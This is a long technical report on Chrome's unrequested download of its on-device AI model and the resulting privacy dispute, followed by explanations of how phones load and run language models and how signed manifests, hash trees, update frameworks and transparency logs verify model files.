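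macOS keeps its own log of changes to files, which Chrome cannot edit. From this log Hanff established that Chrome had created the model's folder on the afternoon of 24 April and moved the finished file into it 14 and a half minutes later. Chrome's own records showed that it had assessed the Mac's graphics memory, and that a feature for downloading the model in the background was switched on. The same switch controlled whether the settings page for on-device AI appeared. Hanff concluded that the user had no means of refusing before the download began.

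The audit visited websites, and one of them could have requested the model in the documented way, but the background feature makes that less likely. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* examines a proposed change to Chrome's public source code and also describes the existing download as automatic on every eligible computer.

Not every computer was eligible for the download. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. In *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*, Sims checked two Windows 11 machines that were a few years old, and Chrome classed both as ineligible. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reports that the site's staff could not find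 the file on any of their test systems. These checks support Hanff's account of what happened on one Mac, but they don't show how many computers were affected.

Users were most annoyed that Chrome downloaded the model again after they deleted it. When Engadget's reporter deleted the folder, it returned within minutes. Google's rule against downloading the model again applies when Chrome itself deletes it. Deleting the file by hand did not switch the feature off, so Chrome treated the model as missing and replaced it.

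#### The legal argument

Hanff's main argument rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule covers any information, so it applies to a file of weights even though the file contains no personal data.

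Much depends on whether the exception applies. Hanff argues that it cannot, because Chrome works without the file, a point that Quartz (2026) also reports. Google could reply that scam detection is part of the browser the user chose to install, and that Chrome adds other components without asking each time. Hanff answers that the model is a separately trained product with its own purpose, not a part of the browser. Google has since weakened its position on necessity by moving the scam check to its servers for some users, which shows that the feature does not strictly need a local model.

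Hanff also relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, arguing that Chrome profiled the computer's hardware to decide whether it qualified. This argument seems weaker because, unlike the ePrivacy argument, it requires the hardware profile to count as personal data.

In the post, Hanff also estimates the electricity and carbon dioxide emissions from sending the model. He assumes 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, or 0.24 kilowatt-hours per copy. At that rate, sending 500 million copies would use 120 gigawatt-hours and emit about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google has not published the number of copies, so Hanff gives a range, from 6,000 tonnes for 100 million copies to 60,000 tonnes for a billion.

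heise online calls the concern exaggerated, because streaming a single film moves as much data. That is a fair comparison for one household, though it doesn't change the total. The energy figure is more doubtful. Network equipment uses much of its electricity whether or not it is busy, so multiplying an average by the number of gigabytes probably overstates what one more download adds.

#### Google's reply and the off switch

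Google responded on 6 May with a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The company said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powered scam detection and functions for developers without sending users' data to the cloud. It said Chrome would remove the model if the device ran low on resources, and that since February Google had been introducing a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads.

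The setting was not yet available to everyone. Android Authority's reporter could not find it in Chrome on a Mac, and heise online's staff could not find it on their systems either. Most users had not seen Google's earlier announcements. *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* (Hamilton, 2026) traces the rollout to Chrome 126 in 2024 and notes that Google had addressed its announcements mostly to developers.

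Shah (2026) reports in *Google defends 4GB background AI downloads amid privacy backlash* that Parisa Tabriz, who heads Chrome, also publicly defended the downloads. Hanff replied in a second That Privacy Guy post that European law requires users to opt in, and that an opt-out therefore cannot satisfy it, especially one that appears only after the download.

Chrome 148 then dropped the words "without sending your data to Google servers", which had appeared in Chrome 147's settings description of the on-device models. In its article *Chrome*, heise online confirmed the change on an office Mac. In a third post, That Privacy Guy suggested that the promise had been false, that Google was about to change how the feature worked, or that Google's lawyers did not want to defend the wording. Hanff argued that the deletion could breach consumer law in the EU and the United States.

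heise online suggested that Google might be preparing to combine local and cloud models, or to open the model to more websites. There is also a simpler possibility. In the scam detection design that Google published in 2025, the local model's findings already went to Safe Browsing servers for a verdict. The old sentence was accurate about where the model ran, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover the whole feature.

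#### What has changed since

Google published a help page on the downloads in May and expanded it over the summer. By August, as Kerns reports, the page listed requirements of about 20 GB of free disk space, an unmetered connection and "sufficient device performance", which it did not define. Most of that space is a safety margin, since the installed models still take about 4 GB. Google's developer guidance already required 22 GB in 2025, so ordinary users may have been learning of an old requirement. Brinkmann (2026) notes in *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices* that Microsoft had also raised its storage requirement for local AI.

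The help page also explains that deleting the file by hand does not turn the features off, so Chrome may download the model again. Switching off "On-device AI" in the settings removes the model and stops Chrome from downloading it again. In October, Origo's *Akár 4 GB tárhelyet is visszakaphatsz ezzel a Chrome-trükkel* (2026), a Hungarian guide to recovering disk space, still gave the same advice.

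A proposed change to Chrome's code would let the browser wait for a sign that the user is interested in AI features before it starts the background download. When Windows Report found the proposal, Google's engineers were still reviewing it, and the automatic download remained in the code. Hanff had asked for a prompt before the first download that gives the file's size and lets the user decline. The change would come closer to that, but Chrome would still not ask the user.

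No regulator or court appears to have ruled on Chrome's download. Hanff filed a formal complaint on the same legal ground with Malta's data protection regulator on 27 April, but it concerns Anthropic's Claude Desktop, according to a That Privacy Guy post. By Hanff's account, the regulator replied that people in Malta cannot use the ePrivacy rules against a technology company established elsewhere. A complaint there about Google might fail for the same reason. That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, from late November 2026, lists the blog's articles to date, and none announces a complaint against Google over the model.

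## Loading and running the model on the device

When the developer of the vocabulary app first photographed an object, the app showed a spinner and no result. Apple's profiling tool showed that the delay came from loading SAM 3, and that much of it was due to specialization. In this step, the device converts a general model package into a form for its own chips and operating system.

### The first launch

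Apple's *Meet Core AI*, a developer talk from June 2026, calls the package that ships with an app a "source representation" of the model. The package suits any Apple device, but no device can run it directly. When an app loads the model, the runtime first checks a cache on the device for a version it has already prepared. If it finds none, it specializes the model in two steps. It compiles the graph by dividing it into segments, planning the calculations and optimizing them. Then it generates executable files, called artifacts, for the processors that will run the model. The runtime caches the result so that later launches are fast.

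Compilation is the slow step. A developer can do part of it in advance, but the phone has to finish it because the final artifacts work only with the device and operating system version that generated them. The vocabulary app's developer moved the remaining wait to a screen that introduces the feature, where the app downloads and specializes the models before the user takes a photo.

Android phones have the same problem. *EdgeFlow* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, took to start on a Xiaomi 15 Pro. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 51.2 seconds. Storing the compiled graph in advance cut this to 10.5 seconds, and loading each layer while the chip worked on the previous one cut it further to 9.1 seconds. Most of the remaining time went on reading weights from flash, the phone's permanent storage.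 The researchers' own system reads less data because it stores less important weights with fewer bits, and it started 1.55 times as fast as the best earlier system.

Compiling in advance can also slow the first launch. The team that moved an image generator to Core AI reported on Apple's developer forums that its first launch on a Mac took 1,152 seconds with precompiled models and about 650 seconds without them.

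Many runtimes load a model by mapping its file rather than copying all of it into memory. The operating system gives every weight a memory address but reads each part from flash only when a calculation needs it. If memory runs short, the system can drop those parts, since the file still holds them. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *mzCache*, contrast this with memory locked by the driver of a graphics chip or accelerator, which the system can take back only by stopping the whole program.

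### Choosing a chip

A modern phone has a main processor, a graphics chip and usually a neural accelerator, such as Apple's Neural Engine. The accelerator specializes in the multiplications that neural networks need and uses little power, but it handles fewer kinds of operations and numbers than the other two. For example, the one in the Xiaomi phone works with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so the main processor has to unpack weights that the file stores with fewer bits. Yan and colleagues also found that three operations that an earlier system ran on the accelerator took on average 2.1 times as long there as on the main processor. Runtimes therefore often divide one model among several chips.

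Developers have only partial control over which chip runs a model. In the older Core ML framework, they can let the operating system choose, or they can restrict the model to the main processor, which Apple's *MLComputeUnits* recommends for apps that might run in the background. Core AI lets them name a preferred chip. In *Compute unit specification for function runs*, a forum thread from June 2026, an Apple engineer explained that when developers choose the Neural Engine as the preferred chip, it runs every operation it can and the other chips run the rest. Developers could restrict a model to the main processor but not to the Neural Engine, and an app could not find out while running which chip had carried out a given operation. The choice of chip affects speed and can also slightly change the model's outputs, even when the weights are the same.

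### The copy that runs is not the published file

The publisher's signature covers the package, but the device runs a version of the model that it has built from the package. For example, Yan and colleagues describe how Qualcomm's compiler merges operations and rearranges the weights to suit the accelerator's memory.

The files a device makes when it specializes a model have a different hash from the package they came from, and the only way to work out that hash from the package is to repeat the conversion. Two phones with different chips make different files from the same package, and a phone makes new files after a system update. To sign the specialized files, a publisher would have to generate them for every combination of device and system version, using a process that produces identical bytes each time. Checking the package confirms what went into specialization, but the cached files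 are faithful to it only if the compiler and cache worked correctly and nobody has altered the files since.

Apple lets apps delete the package after specialization to save space. In the forum thread *Specialized models across OS updates*, an Apple engineer confirmed that even a minor update, such as from 27.1 to 27.2, invalidates the specialized copy, and that the device cannot make a new one without the package. An app that has deleted the package then has to download it again. Deleting it also makes integrity harder to check, because the device no longer has any file to compare with the publisher's hash.

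Even without an attacker, a cache fault can make a device run a different model from the one in the package. The image-generator team reported that, for models compiled in advance, Core AI's cache identifies a model by a hash of its program that doesn't cover the weights. Suppose the scam filter ran on Core AI, and version 5 had the same graph as version 4 but new weights. After the update, the file on disk would be version 5, with a correct hash and signature, but the device would keep using version 4's weights and report no error. On iPhones and iPads, the team found that a separate cache for the Neural Engine remained even after the app was deleted. The team's workaround was to put a hash of the model's contents into the name of every function. This is one team's account of system version 27.0.1, and nobody from Apple had replied two weeks after it appeared.

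### One token, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time. If the vocabulary app has asked for an example sentence and the model has written "The hummingbird drinks from the", the runtime looks up the row for the latest token, "the", in the embedding table. This row is a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers. The list then passes through the model's layers, each of which changes it in two stages.

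The first stage, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer multiplies the list by three tables of weights to get three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the new token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products, written q·k. It then turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The share of token j is

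a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The output of this stage is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. If there were only two tokens and q·k/√d came to 2 for one and 0 for the other, their shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. In the example sentence, a well-trained model would probably give "hummingbird" and "drinks" large shares. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in what engineers call heads, with different weights.

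The second stage, the feed-forward block, works only on the new token's list. It multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a fixed function and multiplies the result by a second table.

After the last layer, the runtime multiplies the list by a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary (about 150,000 in Apple's 2025 on-device model), which gives each possible next token a score. The runtime takes the token with the highest score, or draws one at random in a way that favours high scores. If it picks "flower", that token goes through all the layers next, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

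### Memory bandwidth limits the speed

Each new token uses nearly all the weights. A chip's own fast memory can hold only a small part of them, so they have to come from main memory again for every token, and this usually takes longer than the multiplication. That sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 1.5 GB. If the memory delivers 60 GB a second, the device can generate at most 40 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. Storing the weights at 2 bits would double that limit. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end laptops. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 38 GB, and at 400 GB a second the chip can generate 10 to 11 tokens a second.

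When reading the prompt, the runtime has all the tokens from the start, so it can process many of them in each pass over the weights, and the processor's speed matters more than it does during generation. A long email in the prompt therefore delays the start of the answer, while memory bandwidth determines how fast the rest appears.

Real devices generate tokens well below the rate that their peak memory bandwidth would allow. In Koul's *HybridInfer* (2026), a Galaxy S25+ ran Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits, or roughly 1.5 GB of weights. Yu and colleagues put the peak bandwidth of that phone's memory at 84.8 GB a second, enough for about 57 tokens a second. Koul measured 14 to 24 tokens a second when the phone was cool. One reason for the gap is that no single processor on a phone can use all of the memory's bandwidth.

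### The key-value cache

Attention needs the keys and values of every earlier token. If the runtime recalculated them for each new token, every token would take longer than the one before. Apple's talk demonstrates this with a game in which a model steers a snake. The game slowed with each move because the model reprocessed the whole history. It ran at a steady speed after the developer added a key-value cache, which keeps the earlier keys and values in memory.

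The cache takes up memory of its own:

size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bits per number ÷ 8

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers each, 4,096 tokens and 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 268 MB. At 32,768 tokens, it takes 2.1 GB, more than the 1.5 GB of weights.

The runtime also has to read the cache for every new token. With 1.5 GB of weights and a memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second, a full 268 MB cache lowers the maximum speed from 40 tokens a second to about 34.

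Model designers can shrink the cache by having some layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. In the on-device model that Apple described in 2025, the last 37.5 percent of the layers do this. With the same design, the 32-layer example would store keys and values for only 20 layers, and its cache would shrink to 168 MB.

### A 20-billion-weight model on a phone

At 4 bits, a model with 20 billion weights takes up 10 GB. That is most of the memory in a 12 GB phone, and at 60 GB a second the phone could generate only 6 tokens a second. Yet AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple announced in June 2026 and built in collaboration with Google, has 20 billion weights and runs on iPhones. The full model stays in flash, and only 1 to 4 billion weights are active at a time. (Apple's announcement does not give the number of bits per weight, so the sizes here assume 4.)

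The design is a variation on the mixture-of-experts model. In the usual version, many layers contain a large number of alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model uses a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory.

Reading the weights from flash for each token would be far too slow. *Lever* (2026) gives 5 GB a second as a typical speed for phone flash. If each token needed 1.5 GB of weights, reading them from flash would take 0.3 seconds, and an answer of 200 tokens would take a minute. If the weights were read from memory at 60 GB a second, the same answer would take 5 seconds.

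In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tried fetching experts token by token on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has about 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It has 40 layers and uses 8 of the 256 experts in each, so a token needs 320 experts, or about 566 MB if none of them is already in memory. The app kept the model's other essential weights in memory, and its peak memory use was between 2 and 3 GB in the tests that measured it. It generated only about 2 tokens a second in 512-token answers, and each answer required about 319 GB of reads.

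Keeping recently used experts in memory helped only once the cache was large enough. With room for 303 experts, a cache that discarded the least recently used one never held an expert when the model needed it again, because experts from the other 39 layers had replaced a layer's own by the time the model returned to it. With room for 341, the cache supplied 39 percent of the experts the model needed.

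AFM 3 Core Advanced avoids most of this traffic by choosing experts for the whole prompt. A small part of the model reads the prompt and selects a set of experts, which the device copies from flash into memory. They join the shared experts, which are always active and make up a high proportion of the total, and together they work like an ordinary small model. Even a single 1.5 GB read from flash takes 0.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per token over 200 tokens. The model selects experts again from time to time during a long answer. The weights in memory therefore depend on the prompt, which would complicate checking them there.

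The number of active weights also varies by task. At 60 GB a second, the model could generate at most 120 tokens a second with 1 billion active weights and 30 with 4 billion. Apple uses the 1-billion setting for dictation and for reading text aloud.

If the experts are chosen only once, they may suit the prompt but not every part of the answer. The best published evidence on this is *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Apple's design builds on. The researchers trained a small network to read a prompt and pick which rows and columns of the feed-forward tables the main model should use. A model with 9 billion weights, cut to 3 billion for each prompt, beat an ordinary 3-billion-weight model by 8 percentage points on coding and 5 on mathematics, and came close to the full 9-billion version. Choosing the weights added less than 0.1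 seconds per prompt.

Evidence on the finished product comes mostly from Apple. Its human graders preferred the new dictation in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the old in 17.6 percent. Apple had not published benchmark results for the model when *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* appeared. That article says the model would be available on Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air. These phones have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Other devices that support Apple Intelligence use AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion weights.

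### Speed and heat on real devices

Generating text with a model puts a heavy load on a phone, which has no fan to cool it. *EnerInfer* (2026) explains that a phone normally runs its accelerator and memory at their highest frequencies during generation, although the back of the phone should stay below 42°C for the user's comfort. As the phone heats up, the system lowers these frequencies, which slows the model down.

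In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, quantized to 4 bits. Each device generated the same essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The table also includes Koul's measurements on the Galaxy S25+.

| Device | Model | Tokens per second at first or at peak | Tokens per second after repeated use | Measured by |
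|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.5 | 23.7 | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12.2 | 10.4 | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 131.7 on average | No slowdown from heat | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Galaxy S25+ | Llama 3.2 3B | 14 to 24 | 4 to 13 | Koul |

The iPhone lost more than a third of its peak speed by the third run. Peak speed is the relevant figure for a single short answer, but an assistant that works continuously would run at the reduced speed.

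The table does not show which phone has the better hardware, because Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one unit of each device and ran different software on each. Memory bandwidth, which they describe as the limit on generation speed, does not seem to explain the S24 Ultra's result. At 4 bits, the model's weights take up about 0.75 GB, so generating 12.2 tokens a second means reading about 9 GB a second. The S25+, which uses the same type of memory, has a peak bandwidth roughly nine times as high. Software or power management probably slowed the S24 Ultra.

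The app on Koul's phone was slow, but a more serious problem was that it crashed or stopped responding after 4 to 12 questions in a row. The crash logs pointed to the graphics chip's software, where compilation failed and long prompts got stuck, even when the phone was cool. When Koul restarted the app before every question, short and medium prompts worked, but 22 of 40 long ones had not finished after four minutes. Each restart also added about 4.8 seconds, because the runtime had to compile its graphics code again.

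To complete all 20 runs on the S24 Ultra with the same runtime, MLC-LLM, Tummalapalli and colleagues switched off the display, limited the context to 2,048 tokens and processed the prompt in chunks of 128 tokens. With these settings, the phone took about 91 seconds to process a 258-token prompt, whereas the iPhone took about half a second. A phone may therefore run a model reliably only with settings that make it too slow for conversation.

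### When memory runs out

A model also shares memory with everything else on the phone. Yu and colleagues calculated that five language models, each with fewer than 3 billion weights, would need between 4.7 and 7 GB with unquantized weights and the key-value cache at its maximum size. Phones typically have 12 GB.

A model can respond slowly when the user returns to it from other apps. On a Galaxy S25+, Android reclaimed the idle model's memory for a camera, a game or a video, and when the user came back, the first token took 16 seconds instead of 0.8. The phone had to reload the weights from flash, which reads at 4.2 GB a second, about a twentieth of the speed of its memory.

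The key-value cache is harder to reclaim than the weights, because no file contains a copy of it. Android tries to compress it in memory, but its usual methods saved only 0.2 to 9.3 percent. If memory is still short, Android stops the program and the cache is lost. The runtime then has to reload the weights and process the whole conversation again.

Yu and colleagues built a runtime that frees memory in small pieces, starting with the model's last layers. When a new question arrives, the graphics chip can start computing the first layers while the main processor restores the rest. The first token arrived 2.1 to 5.5 times as fast as with a simpler method that also moved part of the model to flash.

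On Android, Google's AICore keeps Gemini Nano's weights locked in memory and is protected from being stopped, so the model is always ready. However, other apps can't use that memory even when the model is idle, and Android can still evict the key-value cache.

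## Checking that the weights are the published ones

A runtime will usually run any package it can read, so a model that loads and answers normally may still not be the publisher's. To find out, the device has to compare the model's files with a list of hashes it has reason to trust. Software publishers have long used this check for programs. Models are much larger, which makes the check slower, and they often reach the device separately from the app that uses them, which makes it easier to leave out.

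### From hashes to a signed manifest

Suppose version 5 of the scam filter consists of four files. The publisher computes the SHA-256 hash of each one and writes the results in a list, called a manifest. The laptop later computes the hashes again from its own copies. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash the laptop computes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41… | 9c41… |
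| Graph | 07be… | 07be… |
| Tokenizer | e2d8… | e2d8… |
| Settings | 51fa… | b630… |

In this example, somebody has raised the threshold in the settings from 0.8 to 0.95. The weights are unchanged, but the settings no longer match the published ones, so the whole package fails the check.

An attacker who could rewrite the manifest would replace a file's hash with the hash of an altered version, so the publisher signs the manifest with a private key. One signature then protects all four files, because changing a file changes its hash, and changing the hash in the manifest invalidates the signature.

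The laptop first checks the signature with the publisher's public key. It then hashes the package's files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It should also reject the package if a file is missing or if there is an extra file that the manifest doesn't list, since a runtime might load that file too.

Signing every file separately would be weaker than signing one manifest of file hashes for each release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that separately signed parts can become mismatched. For example, an attacker could combine the weights of version 5 with the tokenizer of version 4, and each file would still have a genuine signature. With a single manifest, the tokenizer's hash would not match.

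Keeping one hash per file also saves time, because the device can hash several files in parallel, and if a public site offers the same model in several formats, the user needs to check only the one they downloaded. For extremely large files, the publisher can list a hash for each portion of the file.

### The OpenSSF specification and its key options

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, turned this method into a standard in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the hash of every file in the package and a signature over the whole list. The signature file is stored separately from the model, so it works with any format and the publisher does not have to repackage anything.

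The specification lets publishers choose what kind of key they sign with. The options differ mainly in what the user has to know beforehand.

| Option | What the publisher signs with | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key | The matching public key |
| Self-signed certificate | A private key, with a certificate the publisher made itself | That certificate |
| Private or company certificate authority | A private key, with a certificate from the authority | The authority's own certificate |
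| Sigstore | A key for a single signing, with a certificate that soon expires | Which account should have signed, and which service checks its logins |

A long-lived private key is a target for thieves. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as a case of criminals getting malicious software signed. Publishers can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device, which the signing tool supports, according to OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived key.

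Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher signs a model. When training finishes, the publisher's build system logs in to its account at an identity provider. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The build system signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher uploads the model together with the certificate and proof of the log entry. Users can still verify the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

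The log also helps against a rogue employee, who cannot sign a model in the company's name without leaving a public record, but the company has to watch the log for unexpected signatures.

A valid Sigstore signature is of little use until the user checks whose it is. Anyone with an account can obtain a certificate and put a valid signature on a doctored scam filter. The verification tool therefore asks the user to name the expected account and its identity provider.

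### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to adopt the method. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC model catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models on Hugging Face, beginning with Granite 4.0. In July 2026, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still gave instructions for checking Granite 4.2 and earlier models, though IBM's *signature verification* page calls signing an experimental feature that may change.

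Google tried a different arrangement on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (OpenSSF, 2025) describes a prototype that signed each model automatically when its author uploaded it, using the author's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then verified the signature and displayed the result. This takes almost no effort from authors, but the signature can reveal only changes made after the upload. If malware altered the weights on the author's computer before the upload, Kaggle would sign the altered version.

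CoSAI's paper recommends signing a model as early as possible. If a company signs only at publication, an insider can change the model between the end of training and the release. The paper suggests signing both when training ends and at publication.

NVIDIA and IBM expect users to verify a model by installing OpenSSF's tool and running a command. NVIDIA also tells users to download its certificate from the catalogue's servers. Users who download it each time depend on those servers for both the model and the certificate used to check it, so it is safer to keep a certificate from an earlier visit or compare the new one with a copy from elsewhere.

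No widely used consumer runtime appears to check these signatures by default. Sigstore's developers designed their software so that PyTorch and TensorFlow could sign models automatically when a program saved them, and model sites could verify them on upload. Neither step would make a phone refuse an unsigned file. Ultralytics found that Core AI loads a package even without its hash file.

For models on phones, the OpenSSF signature is probably most useful when an app developer downloads an open model to convert. The developer can confirm that the checkpoint came from NVIDIA or IBM before quantizing it, but then has to sign the quantized package. Volunteers who make GGUF files have to sign theirs too. CoSAI proposes chains of signatures, in which each new version refers to the signed model it came from. A chain would show who made each conversion, but a user would still have to trust the volunteer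 who made the last one.

### Hash trees for large files

To check a 4 GB file against a single hash, the device has to read all of it. At 2 GB a second, hashing takes two seconds, which a user would notice at every launch. Checking only at launch is also a security problem, because that hash doesn't verify parts of a mapped file that the operating system later rereads from flash.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the device check each part of a file as it reads it. The Linux kernel's *fsverity.rst* describes the version built into Linux, on which Android is based. This version usually divides the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block. The system packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating this until one block is left.

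| | Contents | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The file | 4 GB of weights | 976,563 |
| Level 1 | One hash for each block of the file | 7,630 |
| Level 2 | One hash for each block of level 1 | 60 |
| Level 3 | One hash for each block of level 2 | 1 |

The root is the hash of the single block at level 3. The tree adds 7,691 blocks, or about 31.5 MB, which is 1/127 of the file. Three levels are enough for files up to 128³ blocks, about 8.6 GB, so a 10 GB model would need a fourth level.

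To check one block of weights, the device hashes it and compares the result with the matching entry at level 1. It then hashes the level 1 block containing that entry, compares the result with level 2, and continues in the same way up to the root. This takes four hashes over 16 KB of data. An attacker who changes one weight would also have to change a hash at every level, which would change the root.

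The system can keep blocks of the hash tree in memory after checking them, so reading the whole file takes less than 1 percent more hashing than computing a single hash of it. The method suits models such as AFM 3 Core Advanced, which read only some of their weights from flash for each prompt.

Linux has a feature called fs-verity. Once a program turns it on for a file, the file becomes read-only and the system checks its data on every read from storage. If a block does not pass the check, the read fails. A runtime that has mapped the file into memory may then crash, but it will not calculate with the wrong weights.

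On its own, fs-verity detects only accidental damage, because an attacker who can replace the whole file can build a new hash tree for the new contents. A trusted program therefore has to get the file's tree hash from the operating system and compare it with one the publisher has signed. Getting the hash is almost instant, however large the file. But it differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so a publisher whose manifest lists only ordinary hashes would have to sign the tree hash as well.

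A hash tree could also protect the specialized files that a phone generates for its own chip. The phone could record the tree hash when it creates the files and refuse any that later differ. This would not reveal compiler errors, since the phone would record the hash of whatever the compiler produced.

### Why updates need more than a signature

A signature shows that the publisher approved a file at some point, but not that the publisher still wants anyone to use it. Suppose version 4 of the scam filter misses a common kind of fake parcel notice, and version 5 fixes this. Somebody who controls the network between the laptop and the publisher can still send version 4 with its original, valid signature.

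The Update Framework's *Security* lists the ways of attacking an update system. The framework is a free design for software updates. Work on it began in 2009, after two researchers, Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, had found security flaws in all the popular package managers for Linux. Three of the attacks need no stolen key:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an older release than the one the laptop already has or knows about.
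- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the release the laptop has already seen, so that it never learns of a newer one.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files from different releases, such as the new base model and an old adapter.

The framework prevents or exposes these attacks by dividing the publisher's signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own small file.

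| Role | What its file contains | Where the publisher keeps its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that the other roles use | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | On a server that signs automatically and often |

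When the laptop checks for an update, it downloads the timestamp file, the snapshot file, the targets list and then the model. It checks the signature, version number and expiry date of each of the first three files. The model has no signature of its own, so the laptop hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the targets list.

The version numbers stop a rollback. If the laptop has stored targets list 12, which includes version 5 of the filter, it refuses list 11. The list's number can rise even if the model's does not, for example when the publisher removes a file. (Publishers sometimes need to return to an older model themselves, which a later section covers.)

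A freeze attack gets past the version check because the attacker sends nothing older than what the laptop has. Expiry dates expose the attack. If each timestamp is valid for one day, the attacker can replay the last one for at most a day before the laptop rejects it and reports a problem. The framework cannot guarantee that the update arrives, since an attacker who controls the connection can always block it.

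The snapshot file keeps a laptop from mixing releases. Suppose one team at the publisher signs a list of base models and another signs a list of adapters. The snapshot gives the version numbers of both lists at the same moment, so the laptop would detect a new base list alongside an old adapter list. This check shows that the publisher released the two files together, but the publisher must still ensure that the adapter was trained for that base model.

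#### When a thief has a key

Keeping the keys separate limits what a thief can do. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay on a server. A thief who has it can sign fresh timestamps for an old snapshot and so prolong a freeze until the snapshot file expires. The thief cannot add a new model, because that requires the targets keys, which the publisher keeps offline. A role can also require several signatures, such as two from a set of three keys, so that one stolen key is not enough to sign for it.

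The root role can replace any other role's keys by publishing a new list. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. The Update Framework gives the example of an old file that requires two signatures and a new one that requires three, so the new file needs two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A laptop that has been off for a year downloads each intermediate root file in order and checks it against the one before. If thieves obtain enough root keys, safe recovery is nearly impossible.

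Version numbers also give attackers a way to block updates. A thief who holds enough keys can publish files with a very high version number, say 900,000, after which devices reject every genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the publisher replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys, and each device then discards its stored version numbers.

The framework does not cover some cases. A new laptop has no stored version numbers, so only the expiry dates protect it from an old release, and checking them depends on the laptop's clock. The laptop also needs to start with a genuine copy of the root file, which normally comes with the updater. Developers can also implement the checks incorrectly. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU65785* describes a Go implementation of the framework that checked for rollbacks incorrectly, so an attacker could make devices install older software.

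An OpenSSF signature does not provide this protection because it never expires, so version 4 would pass the check indefinitely. That matters little to an engineer who requests and receives a particular release of a Granite model, but an updater that replaces a model overnight must be able to identify the current release.

### Transparency logs

The Update Framework limits the damage from a stolen key, but it still accepts any file with enough valid signatures. An insider, or a thief with all the necessary keys, could sign a special version of an app and send it to one person. A transparency log makes such a version visible by keeping a public list of everything the publisher has released.

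Google began by logging factory images, the complete system software for its Pixel phones. *Pixel Binary Transparency* covers these images for the Pixel 6 and later. In May 2026 Google extended the method to its own Android apps, including Google Play Services, and to Mainline modules, the parts of Android that it updates through its app store. *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". If an app released after 1 May 2026 has Google's signature but is not in the log, Google did not mean to release it.

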